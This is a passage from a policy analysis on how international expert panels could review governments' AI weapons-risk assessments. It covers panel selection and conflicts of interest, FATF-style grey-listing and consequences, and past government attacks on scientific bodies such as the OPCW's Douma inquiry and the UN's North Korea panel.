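| Nomination | Member states propose experts | States and international bodies nominate advisers | Anyone can apply, and states can also nominate |
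| Selection | The Director-General picks 25, after consulting states | The chair picks the writers | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Term | Three years, with a second term allowed | No fixed term, but a fresh look at the advisers after each AI summit | Three years |
| Conflicts of interest | Members tell the Director-General, who can ask them to step aside | Reports should be open about contributors' interests | Candidates and members must disclose them |
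| Control of the text | The board, by consensus, with room for minority views | The chair, with dissent in footnotes or an appendix | The panel, without UN approval |

### A chemical weapons board studies AI

Members of the OPCW board can come from universities, the chemical industry or military organisations, but they serve as individuals. The Director-General can ask the board to judge the scientific merit of a method for checking compliance with the treaty, which is close to a review panel's work. But these are methods for the OPCW's own staff, not methods a government used to clear its own industry.

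The Director-General can also set up temporary working groups, and one of them spent 2025 studying AI. The group's report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), lists 15 members, only three of whom sat on the board. The others included university chemists, an Austrian colonel and a scientist from Google DeepMind.

According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025), the hosts in Shanghai were a Chinese member's institute and an AI centre for the BRICS countries, a grouping of emerging economies. The European Union and the United States helped pay for the group's work. Rivals can evidently cooperate on AI and chemical weapons, at least when neither is under review.

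The Google DeepMind scientist, Michael Kuiper, led the subgroup on planning and automating chemical synthesis. It found that publicly available planning tools mostly point users to routes already in the scientific literature, and that judging a new route still takes deep expertise. There is no sign that Kuiper slanted these findings. But a review panel might have to decide whether Google's models give dangerous help with chemistry, and we could hardly expect B to trust a Google employee to lead that work.

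The group concluded that people could misuse AI tools to design toxic chemicals with less expertise and time. Its 16 recommendations include that the OPCW keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning synthesis and identify warning signs of misuse, such as unusual query patterns. About half of the recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for example to process the declarations that countries submit. The group was not asked to assess any country's tests.

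The group's mandate ended after a year. One subgroup had suggested a permanent AI unit under the board, but the final recommendations propose further monitoring by staff, expert meetings or focus groups. If the OPCW wanted to contribute chemists to an AI review panel, it would probably have to bring back some of the group's members.

The group also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to turn members' contributions into draft text. A review panel should not use a model for this if it is reviewing the products of the company that made it. The model might summarise evidence about its maker too favourably, and confidential material could pass through the company's computers. Running an open-weight model on the panel's own machines would keep that material away from the company and reduce the risk of bias.

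### One chair or 40 members

The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the *International AI Safety Report*. The chair has the final say on its scope and wording, and the advisers from governments and international bodies only comment. This is a quick way to produce a coherent text, but it would be risky for a review panel. If one person had the final say on the review of a country's assessment, that country would only need to discredit that person to dismiss the review.

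The advisers are also an example of what can happen when governments choose the members of a panel. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025 lists 31 nominees, about half of whom worked for governments. Japan nominated Sony's chief technology officer, and the United States nominated a lawyer from the Commerce Department. They would be little use for deciding whether A's markers had scored a laboratory trial correctly, though they may be sensible choices for a group that is also supposed to promote the report at home.

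The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 countries that nominated advisers. The United States is not one of them, but the report was still published. A review panel could not proceed as easily without the country whose assessment it had to read.

Part of the second edition's secretariat came from AISI, the British testing institute. If a review panel used the same arrangement, AISI would help organise the review of its own tests when Britain was reviewed. The panel would need a secretariat outside every institute it might review, or at least a rule that moves the work elsewhere in such cases.

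The UN spread the choice more widely. Its open call lasted about five weeks in autumn 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, the Inquirer reports, and the General Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026, despite an American complaint that the selection had not been transparent.

No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, according to IISD, which reports on UN negotiations. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The members elected Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

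The panel published its first findings about four months after its first meeting. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites studies showing that AI is gradually reducing the expertise people need to develop and use engineered biological agents, but describes the extent of this risk as poorly understood. It also calls the institutions that could independently assess AI's abilities and risks "embryonic".

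The panel would need a new mandate to review A's assessment, because it can only synthesise existing research and treats chemical and biological misuse as outside its scope when military matters are involved. It would probably also need new members, because the UN chose the current ones for expertise in AI and related fields, not weapons science.

The preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and the panel does not expect any member to endorse every point. That is reasonable for a summary of a huge field, but in a review of A's trial, B would want to know which reviewers thought 50 people per group was enough.

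### Rules for a review panel

Governments could nominate reviewers, or experts could apply through an open call. Governments know which of their experts have handled weapons secrets, and can give them time off to serve. They may also find it harder to dismiss the panel's verdict if they nominated some of the reviewers. But they can nominate loyal officials. An open call would reach critics whom no ministry would choose, though a scientist at a weapons laboratory might need permission to apply.

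A panel could accept names from both routes, as the UN did, as long as neither A nor B makes the final choice. The head of the panel's secretariat could choose the reviewers using published criteria and give a reason for each choice. This would not end the suspicion. During the UN appointments, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

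A panel of 40 can represent every region and still have plenty of seats left for particular skills. If a team of eight gives one seat to each of the UN's five regional groups, the organisers can fill only three seats without regard to region. They may still find all the skills they need, but a fixed quota can make a missing specialist very hard to replace.

Reviewers could sit on a standing panel or be drawn from a roster. A standing panel would apply similar standards to every country and learn from its mistakes. But its members' skills could quickly become outdated during a term as long as the UN panel's, which runs until February 2029.

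A roster like the one for greenhouse gas inventories would let the secretariat match each team to its case, but it would also give the secretariat a lot of influence over the result. A sensible compromise would be to appoint a chair and a statistician for three-year terms and draw the other six reviewers from a roster for each case. Someone else would need to chair reviews of the chair's own country.

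**A state's own nationals.** A review panel should exclude nationals of the country under review. The OPCW board and the UN panel do not need this rule because they do not judge a single country. But citizenship is only a rough guide to loyalty. The 15 members of the OPCW's working group came from 14 countries, but their employers were in only 12. A British citizen who has spent 20 years at an American university may depend on American grants, so the rule should also cover employers and major funders.

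If a Chinese assessment rests on transcripts in Chinese, excluding Chinese nationals also removes most of the people who could read them easily. Machine translation would help a lot, but the panel should have at least one fluent reader from another country who can check important passages.

Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies, according to Oweke's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Members must disclose their interests, but Tucker and colleagues noted that the preliminary report contained no individual declarations.

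Tucker and colleagues explain that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, while the UN's climate science panel keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. They want the AI panel to publish its members' interests and to adopt rules on when a member must step aside.

The EU set a stricter standard for the scientific panel that helps it apply the AI Act. According to the European Union (2025), these experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They must also publish declarations of interest. The Commission announced 60 of them in June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. So AI experts can be found even under a strict rule, although those who also understand weapons are much rarer.

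An AI review panel should at least exclude current employees of AI developers and anyone who holds shares in one. Former employees may still hold shares, and one with $2 million worth would gain $100,000 if a favourable verdict raised the price by 5%.

Requiring consensus on the panel's verdict would give every reviewer a veto. If each of eight reviewers has an independent 10% chance of refusing to sign a critical verdict, the chance that at least one will refuse is 57%. The team might then weaken the verdict until everyone could accept it. A better rule would let five of the eight adopt a verdict and have the others publish signed dissents.

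A government under review should be able to correct factual errors but not approve the panel's wording. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate science reports line by line, which gives them a reason to stand by the text, but those reports do not grade the governments that approve them.

### The same few experts

The strictest rules would be hard to adopt because few people understand both weapons science and AI testing. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, argued that advanced expertise on those risks was scarce worldwide and suggested opening some seats on the EU's panel to people from outside Europe.

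Even general AI panels share some of the same people. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel. At least three other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf, have also advised on the *International AI Safety Report*. The two bodies' reports are therefore not fully independent.

The shortage of reviewers is probably worse for weapons. Only three members of the OPCW's AI group came from its 25-member board, although the organisers may have had other reasons to want outsiders. In biology, SecureBio's test designers would be obvious candidates for a review panel, but SecureBio has government contracts, so a strict conflict-of-interest rule would exclude them from almost every case.

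However, no reviewer has to know everything, because a virologist can work with a model tester without either having experience in the other's field. Together, they might notice that A's novices had requested the wrong pieces of DNA on the model's recommendation. They would need time to learn each other's vocabulary, which is another reason to have reviewers meet in person.

### Choosing eight people to review a US or Chinese assessment

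Suppose the panel needs eight people to review a national assessment of biological and cyber uplift, and there are 12 candidates. Six are scientists and engineers with no ties to AI developers or testing institutes: a Brazilian virologist, an Indian statistician, a Dutch designer of medical trials, a Kenyan network defender, a South African expert on past biological attacks and a Polish chemist. The other six have experience in AI testing.

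Under a strict rule, the panel excludes nationals of the country under review and anyone who has worked for or taken money from any AI developer or government testing institute in the past three years.

A case-by-case rule excludes nationals of the country under review and all current employees of AI developers. Other ties count against a candidate only if they are to that country's AI developers or testing institute.

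| Candidate | US review, strict | US review, case by case | Chinese review, strict | Chinese review, case by case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six without AI ties | In | In | In | In |
| British tester of models' biological skills, at AISI | Out | In | Out | In |
| Singaporean tester of cyber agents, at Singapore's institute | Out | In | Out | In |
| Canadian safeguards tester who left OpenAI last year | Out | Out | Out | In |
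| American who runs laboratory trials with novices, partly with US developers' money | Out | Out | Out | In |
| Chinese university scientist who tests models on biology | In | In | Out | Out |
| Chinese tester of cyber agents, at Alibaba | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| **Total eligible** | **7** | **9** | **6** | **10** |
| **With AI testing experience** | **1** | **3** | **0** | **4** |

The strict rule leaves too few people for either review. For the American assessment, the only remaining expert in AI testing comes from China, and the US government would probably object. For the Chinese assessment, none of the six remaining people has testing experience. They could check the statistics, the laboratory work and the threat model, but they would struggle to judge whether poor prompts had hidden what a model could do.

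Under the case-by-case rule, the American review has nine candidates for eight seats. The organisers would naturally drop the Polish chemist, because the assessment does not cover chemical weapons. But the chemist is the only Eastern European candidate, so if every UN regional group must have a seat, the organisers would have to drop someone whose skills they needed more.

The American review would still lack the safeguards tester and the person who has run laboratory trials with novices. The panel could call both as witnesses, who would answer written questions but would not see drafts or vote. It should publish their answers where possible, so that readers can judge how much the verdict relies on people with a stake in it.

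The Chinese review looks much better at first, because all four eligible testers could join, leaving four seats for the people without AI ties. But the team would include an American, a recent OpenAI employee and someone who works for the British government, so Beijing could fairly complain that its rivals had three of the eight seats. Although the rule is worded neutrally, it doesn't have a neutral effect, because most of the testing experience in this pool is in the United States and countries close to it.

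The panel could let the government under review reject one candidate without giving a reason. That would leave eight people for the American review and nine for the Chinese one. Two rejections would leave the American review one person short. Even one rejection is risky, because a government with something to hide could use it to exclude the best tester instead of the most biased one.

A larger pool would help only if it contained different kinds of people. With 60 candidates in the same proportions, the strict rule would leave 30 for a Chinese review, but still none who had tested a model. Testers could become eligible by leaving their jobs and waiting three years, but by then their experience might be badly out of date.

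A one-year wait would be a better compromise for people who leave a government institute and have no shares in a developer. In the longer run, governments could pay university groups in more countries to test open-weight models. These groups would not need a company's money or permission, so their members could gain experience without the ties that would exclude them from the panel.

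## Should a poor review carry consequences, as in FATF grey-listing?

A could carry on as before after a bad review, however carefully governments choose the reviewers. Nuclear peer review missions carry no penalty, so countries can do the same after those. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, goes further. It rates countries publicly, gives them deadlines and puts those with serious weaknesses on its "grey list" for increased monitoring. Banks take the list into account, so a bad review can cost a country money.

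### From questionnaire to grey list

FATF calls its reviews mutual evaluations because member states assess one another. The current round began in 2024 and runs on a six-year cycle, according to FATF (2022). The steps below come from FATF's procedures (2024), which it amended again in June 2026, so some details may have changed.

Assessors give each country two sets of ratings. For each of FATF's 40 Recommendations, such as making terrorist financing a crime, they rate the country's laws and institutions compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. They also rate the country high, substantial, moderate or low on 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities confiscate criminals' money. *Understanding the FATF* (Institute for Financial Integrity, 2026) explains that "low" means a country achieves the outcome to a negligible extent or not at all. A country with excellent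 laws can therefore get low ratings for how it uses them.

The country under review sends FATF an account of its risks and recent legal changes at least seven months before the site visit. A team of usually five or six assessors, mostly from other member states, reads this material and drafts its findings on the country's laws before it travels. FATF also asks other governments how well the country has cooperated with them. An AI panel could do the same with little effort by asking other governments what happened when they requested records from the country under review.

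FATF judges a country's laws largely from documents, but its assessors also visit for 13 to 16 working days, mainly to find out whether the laws work. They can meet banks and other private bodies without an official in the room. A document-only AI panel would have to judge effectiveness from records and interviews.

Delegates from the member states then discuss the report at a plenary meeting, usually for three or four hours. They can order changes to the text only by consensus, so a country that wants gentler wording has to win over all the others. The final ratings largely determine what happens next:

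| Next step | Any one of these is enough |
|---|---|
| Enhanced follow-up, with a report that foreign experts check after about three years | 5 or more "partially compliant" ratings; 1 "non-compliant"; "partially compliant" on any of six core Recommendations; 6 "moderate" outcomes; 1 "low" outcome |
| Referral for possible grey-listing | 15 or more ratings of "partially compliant" or "non-compliant"; 3 of these on the six core Recommendations; 9 outcomes at "moderate" or "low", at least 2 of them "low"; 6 "low" outcomes |

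Countries that avoid all of these thresholds go into regular follow-up and report on their own progress.

A referred country generally has a year to fix its problems before FATF lists it. FATF gives priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in broad money (roughly, cash and bank deposits). If serious problems remain after the year, FATF adopts a new plan with deadlines, asks for a high-level political commitment and names the country publicly. To get off the list, the country must complete the plan and host another visit, which normally lasts two days. If it makes too little progress, FATF can ask its members to treat the country's transactions with extra caution and, later, to take countermeasures.

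FATF also sends countries to this stage if they do not join the system or do not publish their evaluations promptly. A similar rule for AI would stop a country from avoiding a bad rating by never inviting the panel.

*Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (FATF, 2026) lists 22 jurisdictions on the grey list as of June 2026. On 30 October, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. The US Treasury's notice about the change, published by Newsroom America as *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), mentions no additions, which would leave 18. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reports that Vietnam stayed on the list and that FATF warned it about slow reform. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar remain on the stricter "black list".

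### What a listing costs, and who pays

In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that grey-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. For a country with a GDP of $50 billion, that is $3.8 billion.

Countries that FATF lists often have other problems that deter investors, so a before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the effect of listing. Kida and Paetzold used an algorithm to choose, from many economic and political variables, the ones that best predicted capital inflows or grey-listing. They then estimated the effect of listing with those variables held constant. This method stops researchers from picking controls that favor a particular result, but it cannot adjust for anything missing from the data. If, for example, a banking scandal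 both drove away investors and led FATF to list the country, the true effect of listing could be considerably smaller than the estimate.

Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a more modest effect in data from SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. Countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad after being grey-listed, while the number they sent did not change.

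Banks use countries' FATF evaluations in their own risk ratings. Without FATF having to order it, they may ask customers from badly rated countries for more paperwork or turn them away. Local firms then have a reason to lobby their government for reform.

Pressure from listing changes laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries criminalised terrorist financing in line with FATF's standard sooner than unlisted ones. But passing a law does not ensure that firms follow it. For the book *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as would-be customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies, in more than 180 countries. Nearly half of the replies included no request for the proper identification that international standards require. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the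 United States.

Much of the harm from grey-listing falls on poor countries. Seven of the 22 entries on the June list were among the UN's least developed countries. In response, FATF now usually gives such countries two years instead of one to fix their problems, and it can leave them off the priority list if it agrees that they pose little risk. This change is sensible, and an AI panel would need something similar. A country with no AI developers and two officials working on AI should not get a "low" rating for failing to run laboratory trials.

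### The American evaluation of December 2026

None of the June entries was a FATF member. Türkiye and South Africa, both members, were on the list in recent years, so membership does not fully protect a country. But no G7 country has ever been on it, and the latest American evaluation helps explain why.

FATF published its evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), an opinion piece on offshore finance, reports that FATF rated nine of the 11 outcomes high or substantial and found US law compliant or largely compliant on 30 of the 40 Recommendations. The two "low" ratings were for company ownership transparency and for supervision of lawyers, accountants, estate agents and similar professions. FATF put the United States in enhanced follow-up.

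The United States stayed off the grey list without special treatment because it had too few poor ratings to be listed. It had ten poor ratings for its laws, against a threshold of 15, and two "low" outcomes, against a threshold of six, or nine if "moderate" ratings count too. The problem is that counting weaknesses treats a gap in the world's largest economy as one weakness among many. Similarly, missing one route to harm could matter more in an AI assessment than ten minor faults.

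The history of the ownership rating is even more relevant to AI. FATF had already rated this outcome "low" in 2016. In 2024 the United States began requiring many companies to tell the Treasury who owned them, and FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the rating for the law from non-compliant to largely compliant. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies. GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the exemption covered about 99% of the entities that had been required to report, and criticised the gaps this left.

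The 2026 evaluation lowered the rating for the law to "partially compliant" and left the effectiveness rating at "low". The Treasury plans to delete the data it holds on US owners, so a later government that restored the rule might have to collect millions of reports again.

A government could likewise pass a law giving its AI institute the power to demand access to any model, earn a good rating, and exempt nearly every model a year later. FATF can ask for a new review when a country backtracks badly, but it took about 21 months to downgrade the United States after the American exemption. An AI panel should require governments to report such changes within weeks, and mark the old rating as out of date until it has reviewed them.

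### Rating A's laws and A's testing separately

A panel could use FATF's two sets of ratings for five areas: which models and harms the government covers, how independent its evidence is from developers, how well it elicits models' abilities, what it discloses, and whether it fixes problems and retests. Suppose A passes a model-testing law that other countries admire. Its institute is short of money and staff, and the panel finds this:

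| Area | What A's law requires | Law | What A's institute did | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Tests of every advanced model for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber uplift, including models used only inside companies | Compliant | Tested six of eight released models and no internal ones | Moderate |
| Independence | The institute can demand any model and run its own tests | Compliant | Took four of its ten main results from company summaries | Moderate |
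| Elicitation | "Every reasonable effort" to bring out a model's abilities | Largely compliant, as the law sets no minimum | Used a basic chat window and scored below −2 in two of its last three proficiency tests | Low |
| Disclosure | A public report with methods, group sizes and a list of what it withholds | Compliant | Published everything except its computing budgets | Substantial |
| Follow-up | Retests after every major update | Compliant | Retested one of five updated models | Low |

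If the panel scored each rating from 1 to 4 and averaged them, A would get 3.8 for its laws and 1.8 for its practice. The overall average of 2.8 would look respectable, although A's testers could easily miss a dangerous ability. The panel should therefore publish all ten ratings and no total.

The panel could rate the laws from their text alone. To rate the practice, it would need the underlying records and the proficiency results, and A might withhold some of them. FATF expects countries to show that their systems work. According to Pycraft, FATF assessors wrote that the United States "did not demonstrate" that the narrower ownership rule was proportionate to the risks. An AI panel could use the same phrasing, but it should distinguish "not demonstrated" from "low", because B would want to know whether the panel had found poor elicitation or had been unable to check.

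The ratings should measure how well A tests, not how dangerous its models are. If A tests thoroughly and reports a large uplift, it should get high ratings. If dangerous findings lowered the ratings, A could raise them by testing less.

### A certificate backed by trade limits

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most developed proposal for attaching consequences to AI ratings. It suggests an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or models, by checking whether their regulation of civilian AI meets agreed minimum standards and whether they enforce it. National regulators would still deal with the companies, so countries with leading developers would have less reason to fear that an international body might leak their secrets. The organisation could also monitor firms for countries that lack the staff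 to do it.

In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack describe a scheme in which member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. Members could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. They argue that a few major countries could start the scheme, and that others would join in order to trade with them.

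Sanctions often fail because each country hopes that others will bear the cost. Trager and colleagues propose making enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept importing from an uncertified country could lose its own certificate. Governments would then need to coordinate only if they wanted to avoid enforcing the rules.

This solution is clever, but it would also spread the reviewers' mistakes. In the earlier example of 100 assessments, nearly a third of the verdicts against governments were unfair. Banks can decide for themselves how much to worry about an unfair FATF rating, but an unfair refusal of a certificate would oblige every member to stop buying A's goods at once. The evidence from a document-only review is too weak to justify that obligation.

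The import ban would also be hard to apply. A customs officer can see where a car comes from but not whether an engineer used an uncertified country's model to design the brakes. As more firms use AI, a ban that covered the whole supply chain would come close to a ban on all trade with A. A ban only on access to A's models would be easier to justify and police, but it would not stop people from using open-weight models they had already downloaded.

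Trager and colleagues make their plan conditional on enough international agreement about minimum standards, which does not yet exist for AI testing. A review panel could help by showing which requirements reviewers can apply consistently, well before anyone attaches trade limits to them.

### When penalties discourage honesty

Suppose a listing would cost country A $100 million, and its officials discover that their elicitation was poor. If the panel lists A as soon as they admit the problem, admitting it costs A $100 million. If they keep quiet and the panel has a 20% chance of finding out, the expected cost is $20 million. The panel would have to threaten a penalty of more than $500 million for concealment to make admitting the problem cheaper.

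Giving governments time to fix problems encourages them to admit those problems much more than a heavier penalty does. If A can avoid listing by fixing the problem within a year, and better testing costs $15 million, admitting the problem is already cheaper than hiding it. FATF's observation year has the same advantage, although FATF gives it to all referred countries, whether or not they were frank. An AI panel could reserve the extra time for weaknesses that governments report themselves.

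These numbers are invented, and governments care about embarrassment as well as money. If honest testing would force A to restrict a profitable model, A might lose billions by telling the truth, and no reasonable repair period would make up for that. Better detection would help more, for example by protecting testers who report concealment.

The threat of listing could also make developers less candid. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its biological filters had been off on some platforms for eleven months. If a disclosure like that could make a country more likely to be listed, the government would have a reason to discourage it, and companies might look less hard for other gaps.

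However, a review without consequences is easy to ignore. Japan took more than 12 years to give its nuclear inspectors the access that reviewers had recommended in 2007. Mild but predictable consequences would probably suit AI best. The panel could publish its ratings, return after a year and report which problems the country had fixed. It would name a country publicly only for refusing review, concealing evidence or failing to act on serious findings, and never for reporting that a model was dangerous.

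A year is a long time to leave weak testing in place, and other governments should not treat A's findings as reliable during that time. They could adopt this policy from the day the ratings came out, as a precaution rather than a punishment.

### Could any list bind the United States or China?

Both countries belong to FATF, and the latest evaluation shows that a powerful state will accept a demanding review. The United States hosted the assessors for nearly three weeks and now has two published "low" ratings and three years to improve them. Before the result, Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* asked whether Washington would react with "reform or bluster". It is too early to tell, but the Treasury's November press release presented the evaluation as recognition that the American system is effective. This was selective but not false, since nine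 of the 11 outcomes were good.

Countries accept reviews much more readily than listings. FATF needs a consensus of its members to issue a public statement about a country, so a few determined allies of that country could probably block the statement. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 (FATF 2026), yet Russia was on neither the grey list nor the black list in June 2026. If FATF can't agree to list a member it has suspended, an AI body is unlikely to agree to list the United States or China.

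Even without a veto, a listing of the United States or China would be hard to enforce. Banks can usually avoid a small listed country at little cost, but few could stop dealing in dollars. A country that cut itself off from American models would lose access to much of the most capable AI, and its own companies would object. Anyone with a copy of a Chinese open-weight model could keep using it. Either government could also retaliate against the panel or the countries that supported it.

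A grey list could bind small and medium-sized countries, most of which do not develop the most capable models. That would repeat FATF's unequal treatment in a field where the two largest powers account for much more of the danger.

B could impose some consequences without other countries' agreement. It could refuse to accept A's "no dangerous uplift" finding as a substitute for its own assessment, require an independent test before its ministries buy A's models, or ask A's companies for stronger safeguards on accounts in B. B alone might be too small a market for A's developers to care. If 20 countries used the same ratings in this way, the developers would face 20 sets of extra checks and have good reason to ask their own government for better testing.

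They might settle for asking A to get a better rating. The Institute for Financial Integrity similarly distinguishes between firms in countries with poor FATF results that push for real improvement and those that may push only for a better standing. The panel would have to make a better rating hard to get without real improvement, mainly by basing its ratings for practice on records and proficiency tests instead of on A's new laws.

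## What happens when governments attack the experts?

If state A cannot get a better rating, it can try to make the rating worthless. Governments have often treated scientific and technical bodies this way, and their methods are fairly predictable:

| Method | What A could do to a review panel | Could A do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute the mandate | Argue that the panel may summarise science but not judge a government | Yes |
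| Discredit members | Point out that a reviewer once worked for a rival developer | Yes |
| Leak or distort internal dissent | Publish an early draft in which two reviewers called the testing adequate | Yes, if it can get the draft |
| Withhold data | Refuse to share its underlying records, then complain that the panel hasn't read them | Yes |
| Cut money | Stop paying its share of the panel's costs | Only if it pays a large share |
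| Veto renewal | Block the vote that extends the panel's mandate | Only if the rules give it a veto |
| Leave | Withdraw from the scheme and encourage its allies to follow | Yes |

### Leaked dissent over Douma

On 7 April 2018 a chemical attack killed 43 civilians in Douma, a suburb of Damascus, according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sent a fact-finding mission. In March 2019 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon, but its mandate did not allow it to identify the attacker.

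The evidence included two gas cylinders, one on a balcony and the other on a bed under a hole in the roof. Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had helped the mission from Damascus, wrote his own assessment of them. He thought the cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from the air, which would suggest that rebels had faked the attack. In May 2019 a group that defended the Syrian government published the leaked assessment. Brendan Whelan, a former inspector who had written most of an early draft report, then claimed that the OPCW had manipulated evidence to reach a conclusion it had fixed in advance. Russia, Syria's main ally, had promoted claims of fakery since an earlier attack in 2013.

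The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) concluded that both men had broken its secrecy rules. Henderson had given university professors a USB drive that contained some of the organisation's most sensitive material. The investigators did not have enough evidence to say that either man had sent the assessment to the website. They also found that the mission had done most of its analysis in its last seven months, after both men's involvement had ended.

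The OPCW's finding has held up. In January 2023, a separate team assigned to identify attackers blamed at least one Syrian air force helicopter. Oñate (2023) presented that team's report in *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council*.

Even so, the dispute has continued for years. In late 2025 an international employment tribunal ordered the OPCW to pay Whelan €20,000 for censuring him without due process. He had asked for €350,000. The tribunal did not consider what had happened in Douma, according to *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026), but supporters said the ruling vindicated him. Whelan (2026) wrote more cautiously that it was not "an absolute win".

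Some of the criticism was fair. The OPCW told Henderson to pass his assessment to the team that identified attackers, because it concerned who was responsible. That decision was defensible, but the mission's final report did not mention the assessment. A paragraph explaining the decision would have made the leak much less damaging. Other criticism was unfair. Whelan reportedly claimed that the unpublished draft had called Douma a "non chemical-related event", but the draft listed that as one possibility and did not rule out a chemical attack.

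An AI panel could easily repeat the OPCW's mistake. If one reviewer thought A's threat model was wrong but the panel's mandate covered only A's tests, the others might reasonably leave the point out. If a memo from that reviewer leaked later, it would look like suppressed evidence.

Russia also misused a leak in the Salisbury poisoning case. In April 2018 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted a confidential laboratory report that mentioned BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and suggested that BZ, not a nerve agent, had poisoned the victims. The quotation was accurate, but few listeners could have known what it meant until the OPCW explained a few days later that the BZ came from a control sample it had included to check the laboratory's work.

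### Russia's veto of the North Korea panel

In 2009 the UN Security Council set up a panel of experts to monitor sanctions on North Korea. Its March 2024 report covered 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. The panel was also investigating reports that North Korea was supplying weapons to Russia for its war in Ukraine.

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained. Russia's ambassador said the experts had been recycling biased Western information. Russia had also wanted the Council to start reviewing the sanctions every year. The panel's mandate ended on 30 April. In its last days, its experts told the Council's sanctions committee that debris from a strike on the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv came from a North Korean ballistic missile.

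The complaint about Western information had some basis, because the panel relied partly on what governments chose to give it. But Russia could have proposed stricter rules on evidence. Ending the panel did not improve its sources, and it removed a body investigating Russia's own conduct.

In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up a replacement outside the UN. The replacement published its first report in May 2025, so monitoring continued, but its members are the United States and ten of its allies and close partners. A government that distrusts the United States has less reason to believe this group than the earlier panel, which the whole Security Council had created.

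Strong physical evidence did not protect the panel in this case, because a government with a veto does not need to refute the experts' findings.

### Climate scientists' stolen emails

In 2007 the IPCC, the UN's climate science body, said that the climate was unequivocally warming and that there was a more than 90% probability that human activity had caused most of the recent warming. In November 2009, weeks before a climate summit in Copenhagen, someone published more than 1,000 emails stolen from the University of East Anglia in England, whose researchers had contributed to the IPCC's reports. The police never identified the thief, so there is no basis for blaming a government. But governments did use the emails. Saudi Arabia's chief climate negotiator told the BBC that they showed no relationship between human activity and climate change.

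An independent inquiry into the emails, led by Muir Russell, a former British civil servant, reported in July 2010 that the scientists' rigour and honesty were not in doubt. To test the charge that the researchers had controlled the temperature data, the inquiry team downloaded public weather station records, wrote its own code and got much the same warming trend in less than two days.

However, the inquiry criticised the university and its scientists for a consistent lack of openness, and found that a 1999 graph was misleading because it came without an explanation of how the researchers had joined different kinds of data.

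At about the same time, a real mistake came to light in the IPCC's 2007 report, which had claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper that disputed alarming accounts of the glaciers' retreat, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". Two months later the IPCC admitted that the 2035 date had no proper basis, so the government's criticism had been at least partly right.

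The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. In August 2010 the council called the IPCC's assessments successful overall, but recommended a conflict-of-interest policy, a shorter term for the chair and clearer reasons for authors' stated confidence. The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy the following year. Its main findings remained intact after the dispute and its rules improved, probably because it had let outsiders examine its procedures.

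### China and the origins of COVID-19

In early 2021 a team of 17 international and 17 Chinese experts spent four weeks in Wuhan, where doctors had found the first known cases of COVID-19. The World Health Organization (WHO) had convened the international half. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said afterwards that the team had asked for raw data on 174 early patients and received only a summary.

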